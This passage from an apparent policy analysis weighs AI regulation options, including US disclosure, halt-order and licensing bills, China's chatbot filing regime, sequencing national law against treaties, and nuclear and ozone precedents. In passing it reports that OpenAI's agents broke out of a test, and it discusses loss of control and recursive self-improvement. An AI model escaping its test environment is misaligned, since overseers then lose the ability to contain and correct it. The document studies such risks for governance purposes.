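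Congress can get around a veto threat by attaching a measure to a bill that the president needs. Leaders of both parties in the House want to use this year's defense bill to restrict chip exports, even though the administration has approved many chip sales to China. This approach works well for export controls, which affect China and a few chip companies. A license would be harder to pass this way, because the largest companies in America would lobby against it, or at least over its details.

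Congress could probably pass a law that makes the September accord binding. It would require outside audits and incident reports, and might let the government halt a model in an emergency. Trump has already endorsed the audits, the companies have promised them, and Democrats could present the law as a first step. In return, Republicans would want at least some preemption of state law. Some business leaders would support the law too, since their group Leadership Now Project has asked for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and a power to halt catastrophically risky models.

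### China approves chatbots but leaves training alone

China has come closest to a working license for AI. Under interim measures that seven agencies issued in July 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice, that includes any general chatbot.

The company first tests its own service against a technical standard that lists 31 risks. It must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to 1,000 questions drawn from the bank must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse. The company then files the results with the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs its own tests before passing the application to the national office. By the end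 of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

What Chinese law calls "filing" works like a release license for public AI services, although it is supposed to be a lighter procedure. Officials can reject an application or send it back, and the company cannot open the service to the public until they accept it. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and had to wait until the end of August to open it to everyone.

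However, the license is meant for a different danger, as most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, privacy and other people's rights. A pass mark of 90% may be good enough for embarrassing answers, but a model that gave useful help with a pathogen one time in ten would be extremely dangerous. The measures also exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model of any size and run it internally or sell it only abroad without going through the process. A Chinese company whose agents broke out of a test, as OpenAI's did, would not have needed approval for the model beforehand.

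China already has officials and a procedure for prior approval and is used to requiring it, so it could add tests for hacking or biological weapons more easily than Washington could set up a licensing office. It might want to add them, since its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security and critical infrastructure (Vesti.bg, *Китай отговори*, 2026).

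A limit on training is much less likely. When reporters asked about the American executives' call for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook". Beijing had some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei combined his call with a demand for tighter chip controls on China. In line with its statements, the government is backing Huawei, DeepSeek and others to catch up. China might reconsider if the United States stopped first or if a Chinese model caused a disaster at home, but it shows no sign yet of preparing for either.

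### Europe and countries without leading developers

The European Union already has powers to evaluate and recall models, so it can act without new legislation, but it is less clear whether it wants to. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen backed the calls for a slower pace in September and invited the leading labs to discuss how Europe could help. But the EU had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in AI, and its only serious contender is the French company Mistral. A Commission that wants more European models will probably use its powers to demand information and fixes from developers, and keep recalls for emergencies. It has shown no interest in requiring a license to train models.

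In several of the countries in the Public First poll, most people said it was acceptable to fall behind in AI if that meant a safer approach. Countries without leading developers could act on that view by requiring licenses to sell AI in their own markets. They would give up fairly little by doing so, but it would have little direct effect on training.

Few of these governments are under much pressure to act. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. Many governments worry more about being left out of the technology than about losing control of it, which fits what they told the UN about wanting help to build their own expertise. The 22 leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal are an exception, but signing doesn't oblige them to act.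 One of their governments would show more commitment by making access to its market depend on the testing that the appeal calls for.

### Outcomes in order of likelihood

A rough estimate of the chance that the United States enacts a measure is the chance that both houses pass it, multiplied by the chance that the president then signs it or Congress overrides his veto. The inputs below are illustrative judgments for the two years of the next Congress.

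| Measure | Both houses pass it | It then becomes law | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audits | 75% | 70% | about 53% |
| Emergency halt orders | 55% | 60% | 33% |
| License for release | 25% | 30% | about 8% |
| License for training | 10% | 25% | about 3% |
| General pause | 4% | 25% | 1% |

Governments are likely to act first on disclosure and audits because both already exist. Three US states have enacted disclosure laws, the EU requires testing and incident reports, and the leading American companies have promised Trump they will hire auditors. A fight over preemption is the main thing that could stop a federal version, but even then the state laws would remain unless a court struck them down.

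Halt orders come next. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act both include one, and both had Republican co-authors. The power to order a halt burdens no one until it is used, so it is easier to vote for than a license. In June the administration took a model off the market without a new law, so another such order is more likely than the 33% in the table, which covers only legislation. That experience might also make Trump reluctant to sign a bill that gave companies better ways to fight such orders.

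China's existing approvals are a precedent for release licenses, and the American restrictions of last summer were a brief, informal one. A licensing law passed by Congress would need a regulator, which the White House says it doesn't want. Licenses are more likely outside the United States. China could add catastrophic risks to its approvals, and a medium-sized country could license sales at home. Over the next few years, several countries could easily adopt release licenses while the United States remains without one.

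Training licenses rank lower because no major government requires them and because the public sees nothing when a company trains a model. They would also directly affect the race with China, while a release license would let American companies keep developing their best models internally. The closest existing rule, in the EU, requires developers to notify the Commission of their most powerful models but does not let it refuse permission.

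A general pause is the least likely measure, despite its popularity in some polls. Supporters are organized and have allies in the new Congress. Crowell & Moring mentions William Lawrence, an incoming Michigan representative who campaigned for a pause, and Representative Ro Khanna, who plans a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place. But the president opposes a pause, China rejects the idea, and the companies that asked for a slowdown mostly want one that lets them keep working.

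A worse incident could change these odds quickly. Suppose there is a 25% chance of one during the next Congress, severe enough to raise the chance of a release license to 40% and of a general pause to 10%. If the odds without such an incident stay as in the table, the overall chance of a release license rises to about 16%, and of a pause to about 3%. Nearly two-thirds of the license's chance, and more than three-quarters of the pause's, would come from scenarios in which the incident occurs. After such an incident, Congress would write the law in a hurry and would probably start from whichever bill was already drafted.

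## Putting national and international steps in order

A law that Congress drafts in a hurry could contain all the right measures but start them in the wrong order. Governments face a similar problem when they decide whether to pass domestic rules before an international agreement or wait for one.

### The order inside a country

Licensing requires a funded regulator whose evaluators have access to models and standards to test them against. If licensing starts before the standards exist, officials can only approve everything, refuse everything or rely on intuition. Nobody can properly end a pause that starts before there is a regulator. A power to halt one model needs less preparation, but officials won't know when to use it without incident reports.

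In the United States, federal preemption adds another risk. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI calls for "reverse federalism", in which Congress adopts the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws and then overrides the states. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could override the state laws years before CAISI has working tests, leaving neither level of government with working rules. Congress could close part of the gap by copying California's definitions and penalties, but there is no agreed way of measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement for it to copy.

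According to DLA Piper, the draft Great American AI Act would preempt state rules on how developers build models, and the preemption would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would move the three states' frontier safety rules to the federal level. The Institute for Law and AI opposed passing the draft as written, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The later FRONTIER Act narrows preemption to three specific functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

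Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to the length. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a December panel (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, answered that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. Congress could meet both concerns by preempting one duty at a time. A state's rule on incident reports would lapse on the day federal reports began, and its audit rule on the day federal audits began. Representative Ted Lieu accepted preemption on roughly these terms in 2025, saying that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing" (Broadband Breakfast 2025, *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks*).

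### What a late start costs

Suppose again that the danger arrives after a random, exponentially distributed time with an average of two years. A measure that starts t years from now is then ready before the danger with probability

e^(−t/2).

The table applies this to the delays in some real laws and bills, counted from the day each becomes law.

| Measure | Delay | Chance that it is ready before the danger |
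|---|---|---|
| California's disclosure law | 3 months | 88% |
| FRONTIER Act's rules, if officials meet the deadline | 6 months | 78% |
| EU AI Act's duties on frontier developers | 12 months | 61% |
| Illinois's annual audits | about 17 months | 49% |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act | 18 months | 47% |
| European Commission's power to enforce its duties | 24 months | 37% |

The FRONTIER figure is generous because a Commerce Department official would first have to write the rules for licensing private verifiers, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). If licensing the verifiers took six more months and their first assessments another six, the bill would provide no outside check for 18 months either.

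Lawmakers also have to pass the bill first. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who was on the same panel as Fiefia, did not expect the president to sign a comprehensive AI law within a year. If SAFE took a year to pass, its chance of being ready in time would fall from 47% to 29%.

Lawmakers can't fix this by making everything start in three months, because standards take time to write. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law that requires companies running critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled which incidents count.

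A better approach is to give each part of the law its own start date. Suppose a halt power alone would prevent half of the danger, and a halt power together with licenses would prevent 80%. If both start after 18 months, they can only prevent danger that arrives after that, which has a 47% chance, so the law prevents 47% × 80%, or about 38%, of the danger. If the halt power starts after three months and licenses still start after 18, the law also prevents half of the danger in the 41% chance that it arrives between those dates, and the total rises to about 58%.

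The early law should do more than permit emergency shutdowns. Fathom asked Congress to let the government push companies to fix weaknesses in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. That power would be useful while there are no licenses. Funding should come early too. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. Congress could increase CAISI's funding this year without settling the arguments about licensing.

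### The case for national rules first

Belfield describes a route from national regulation to a treaty. Once governments had rules for large training runs, an International AI Agency, modeled on the IAEA, would align their standards and check that each government applied them. Under a later Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large numbers of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

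The chip agreement would give states a reason to accept the agency's inspections. Because so few countries control the chip supply, a small group could start the agreement. Other states couldn't get around it for long by stockpiling chips, which go out of date quickly. A registry to track chips could begin with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. But Belfield thinks that building these institutions could take years or decades, and that the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. A treaty without China would not settle the argument about racing.

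National regulators would still help international negotiators. Their inspectors would have learned which records reveal an unreported training run. Negotiators could reuse wording from national rules that courts and companies had already tested. And a government that had refused a license to one of its own companies would be more convincing when it asked other governments to do the same.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* offers a template that many countries could adopt. Each country would turn its AI safety institute into a regulator that issues three kinds of license: for training runs above 10^25 operations, for data centers above 10^17 operations per second, and for applications built on a licensed model. The data center threshold is very low. About 100 of the leading chips of 2023 would reach it, and running at 40% of their theoretical maximum speed, they would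 take nearly eight years to perform 10^25 operations.

Not everyone wants safety institutes to become regulators. A 2024 report from the Tony Blair Institute urged Britain to keep its institute independent and focused on science, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. Turning an institute into a regulator saves time because the staff are already there, but companies may show less to testers who can refuse them a license. A government could instead keep testing at the institute and create a small, separate office to decide on licenses.

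Some evidence suggests that separate rules can converge without a treaty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that laws and bills in five American states share their core priorities with international approaches. But the overlap is mainly in requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, which is the easiest duty to accept. Governments would find it much harder to agree on when to refuse a model.

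PauseAI (2024), which campaigns for a pause, wanted individual countries, especially the United States, to pause immediately, but did not expect any country to maintain a pause for long if others did not pause too. It therefore called for a treaty and an international agency that would approve large training runs.

### The case for an agreement first

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts from the view that a halt has to cover every country. It estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if both countries halted without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Someone who accepts these figures could reasonably want the United States to keep its lead so that it has something to offer in negotiations.

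National rules can also make an agreement harder to reach, because companies and officials get used to them and then defend them. The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval above 10^22. A national license that applied only above 10^26 would leave companies free to do training runs almost 100 times larger than the treaty would allow. By the time diplomats proposed the lower limit, those companies would have customers, investors and a regulator used to the higher one. Mismatched rules already exist in the United States, where California and New York set different deadlines for reporting incidents.

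The paper proposing the draft treaty admits that governments don't yet have the political will for it. A government that wants an international agreement first would therefore have to wait, and would need some other protection in the meantime.

### Britain's choice

Britain is seeking international agreement before it legislates. On November 30, Prime Minister Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament, that common international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, but he gave no timetable for the bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). His party's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticized the lack of a bill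 more than a year later. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a bill and a new regulator, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. In its reply, the government emphasized the regulators Britain already has.

Burnham's argument has merit because most frontier developers are abroad, so Britain may gain more by shaping other countries' rules than by writing its own. He told the UN in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" between the United States, Europe, China and emerging powers, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. A strict British law could make the US government less willing to listen to Britain.

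His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has a weaker argument. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacks the infrastructure and its copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The lawyer John Buyers replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that copies protected material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but nobody has forbidden it to train. Copyright also doesn't protect the British public from a dangerous model trained in California.

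After the Bletchley summit in 2023, Britain's Science Secretary, Michelle Donelan, defended seeking global agreement rather than a new AI law. She said a law would take about a year and "we don't have a year to wait", according to The Independent's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*. Three years later, Britain has neither the law nor a binding agreement.

Delay could do harm this time too. If Britain starts drafting after the Manchester summit in November 2027, and the bill takes Donelan's one year, it will pass about two years from now. If the danger is on average two years away, the law has a 37% chance of being in time. Starting to draft now would raise that chance to 61%.

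Britain could get much of the benefit of both orders by passing a short bill now. The bill would give AISI a legal right to examine models and would require developers to report incidents. Both measures follow from principles Burnham wants the G20 to adopt. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister even suggested that independent experts might work inside the labs. British officials have already threatened to legislate if developers are not open about new models, and a drafted bill would make that threat more credible.

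The right order is less clear for emergency powers. The British government has rejected a "kill switch" for AI models. A British order could not switch off a model in an American data center, but it could stop companies from selling access to it in Britain. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* therefore goes too far in arguing that a kill switch can work only with international agreement.

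### How the order worked out before

Nuclear diplomacy began with a dispute over whether disarmament or international controls should come first. In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. America would give up its bombs once the controls were running. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons before settling the controls. Neither side would go first, and the plan failed.

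Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act without waiting for an international agreement, and President Truman signed it in August 1946. The act gave the government a monopoly over nuclear material and ended most sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. That helped persuade Britain to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. A second act in 1954 allowed licensed private reactors and more cooperation with other countries. The IAEA followed in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

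This is the order Belfield recommends, and it eventually produced inspections that most countries accept. But the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Four more countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1968, and the IAEA's model agreement for wider inspections came in the early 1970s. If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, countries will have to rely mainly on national law during a similar wait for international inspections.

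The ozone treaty is better evidence for moving first. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, then common in spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Manufacturers switched to other propellants, so diplomats could point to a ban that had worked without much hardship.

National rules then slowed the treaty talks. The countries that had banned aerosols wanted everyone else to ban them. The European Community had limited its production capacity instead, and wanted a treaty that did the same. Each side was asking the other to change while changing little itself, and the 1985 Vienna Convention contained no limits. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the American manufacturer DuPont, which faced possible further rules at home, came out in favor of international limits.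 Both helped to end the deadlock, and states signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. An American AI license might change companies' interests in the same way, since a developer that has to obey strict rules at home has a reason to want them abroad.

The nuclear test moratorium shows how a pause with no legal text can weaken. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain finished their planned tests and stopped at the end of October, and after two more Soviet tests in early November, none of the three countries tested. They had not agreed on inspections or an end date. In December 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb two months later.

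On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in a little over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. Soviet scientists had clearly been preparing during the halt. Still, the moratorium had lasted almost three years, longer than most proposed AI pauses. In 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where they could not agree on inspections. An AI pause that began as parallel promises would need monitoring early on, because developers could also use the time to prepare for a rapid restart.

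Seabed mining is the best warning about national licenses. In 1980, while states were still negotiating the Law of the Sea, Congress passed a law that let American companies get licenses to explore for minerals in international waters. Congress meant the law to be temporary. It banned commercial mining before 1988, allowed the government to recognize licenses from countries with similar laws, and set up a fund to share revenue under a future treaty. Officials issued four exploration licenses in 1984.

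States finished the convention in 1982 and rewrote its mining rules in 1994, largely to satisfy the United States and other industrial countries, but the United States never joined. The international authority has still not finished its code for commercial mining. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits under the 1980 law, which was meant as a temporary step toward the treaty but now lets the United States bypass it.

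The aerosol ban restricted American companies, while the seabed law gave them a claim to something that other countries also claimed. Foreign governments can build on restrictions more easily than on claims. An AI license is partly a restriction and partly a claim, because it blocks some models but also gives the holder an official permission that the holder has reason to defend.

### Clauses that keep a national law open

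A licensing law should therefore state that a later international agreement can change the terms of any license without compensation to the holder. Several other clauses can help connect national rules to an agreement.

A sunset clause makes a rule lapse unless the legislature renews it. A review clause only requires officials to reconsider the rule, for instance within 90 days of a new treaty. Review suits licenses better, because opponents could end a license with a sunset date by stalling its renewal. A sunset suits preemption and emergency powers, where the greater worry is that they will last too long. Even so, a three-year term like the one in the Great American AI Act is long. If the danger is two years away on average, there is a 78% chance that it arrives before the term ends.

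**Mutual recognition of tests.** Countries can accept one another's test results and still make their own decisions about licenses. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have done this with chemical safety tests since 1981. If five countries each needed eight weeks to test a model, a developer that applied to them one after another would wait 40 weeks. If the other four accepted the first country's results, and all five then took one week to decide at the same time, the developer would wait nine weeks.

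AI testers already have a forum where they could arrange this. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes a network that Britain coordinates, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. China is not a member. Members would need to check one another's methods regularly, or developers would take every model to the most lenient tester.

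**"If others join" triggers.** The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals, had ratified it. An AI law could use a similar test to decide how long a pause lasts. For example, a six-month pause could extend to 18 months if countries with 85% of the world's AI supercomputing power also paused. On the UN panel's figures, that would require both the United States and China. The first six months should apply whether or not others join, because otherwise each rival would have a veto. The law would also have to name the official who certifies that others have paused and specify the evidence required.

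The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so joining had a commercial benefit. Belfield's chip agreement would work similarly. He expects complaints from large importers without their own frontier rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and more tension with China. But existing controls already cut China off from the best chips, with no stated way to regain access. A published condition would at least give China something to negotiate over.

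### A timeline from January 2027

The timeline below is for a government that hosts leading developers and has the votes to pass a short law in three months. The national dates are illustrative, but the UN and G20 meetings are real.

| Date | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Introduce a short bill on incident reports, evaluators' access and halt orders. Start hiring evaluators. | Send the text to other countries' testing bodies. |
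| April 2027 | The short law takes effect. | Offer to exchange incident reports. |
| May 2027 | Introduce the licensing bill. | Present its definitions at the UN Dialogue in New York. |
| October 2027 | Pass and fund the licensing law. Publish draft test standards. | Invite foreign inspectors to a data center for a trial. |
| November 2027 | Decide whether the tests are good enough to do without a pause. | At the Manchester summit, seek mutual recognition of tests and announce any pause. |
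| January 2028 | Start a six-month pause if the tests are too weak. | Extend it if the trigger is met. |
| July 2028 | Open the licensing office. Replace state or regional rules as each national duty starts. | Accept recognized foreign tests. Begin trade conditions. |
| January 2029 | Review the law. | Bring it into line with any agreement. |

If the danger is two years away on average, the halt power has an 88% chance of being ready in time, compared with 47% for the licenses.

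The pause starts late because of the race with China. If the United States stopped in April 2027 and waited for the licensing office to open, the pause would last 15 months, nearly twice the country's estimated lead of eight months. A six-month pause would stay within that lead. The drawback is a 28% chance that the danger arrives between April and the end of 2027, when officials could respond only with halt orders. The short law should therefore let them bring the pause forward if a model fails a test named in the law.

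If the Manchester summit fails, the national steps can go ahead as planned, but the pause will probably last only six months. If it succeeds, the government will already have evaluators, incident reports and draft standards to help it carry out its promises. A country with few developers, such as Britain, could leave out the pause and keep most of the other steps.

Congress would probably need much longer than three months to pass the short law. An American president could still expand testing within existing budgets, share test methods with allies and invite foreign inspectors into a willing company's data center. The other dates would slip, and each three-month delay would cut the chance of being ready in time by about an eighth. If the whole schedule slipped by a year, the chance of having the licenses ready in time would fall from 47% to 29%.
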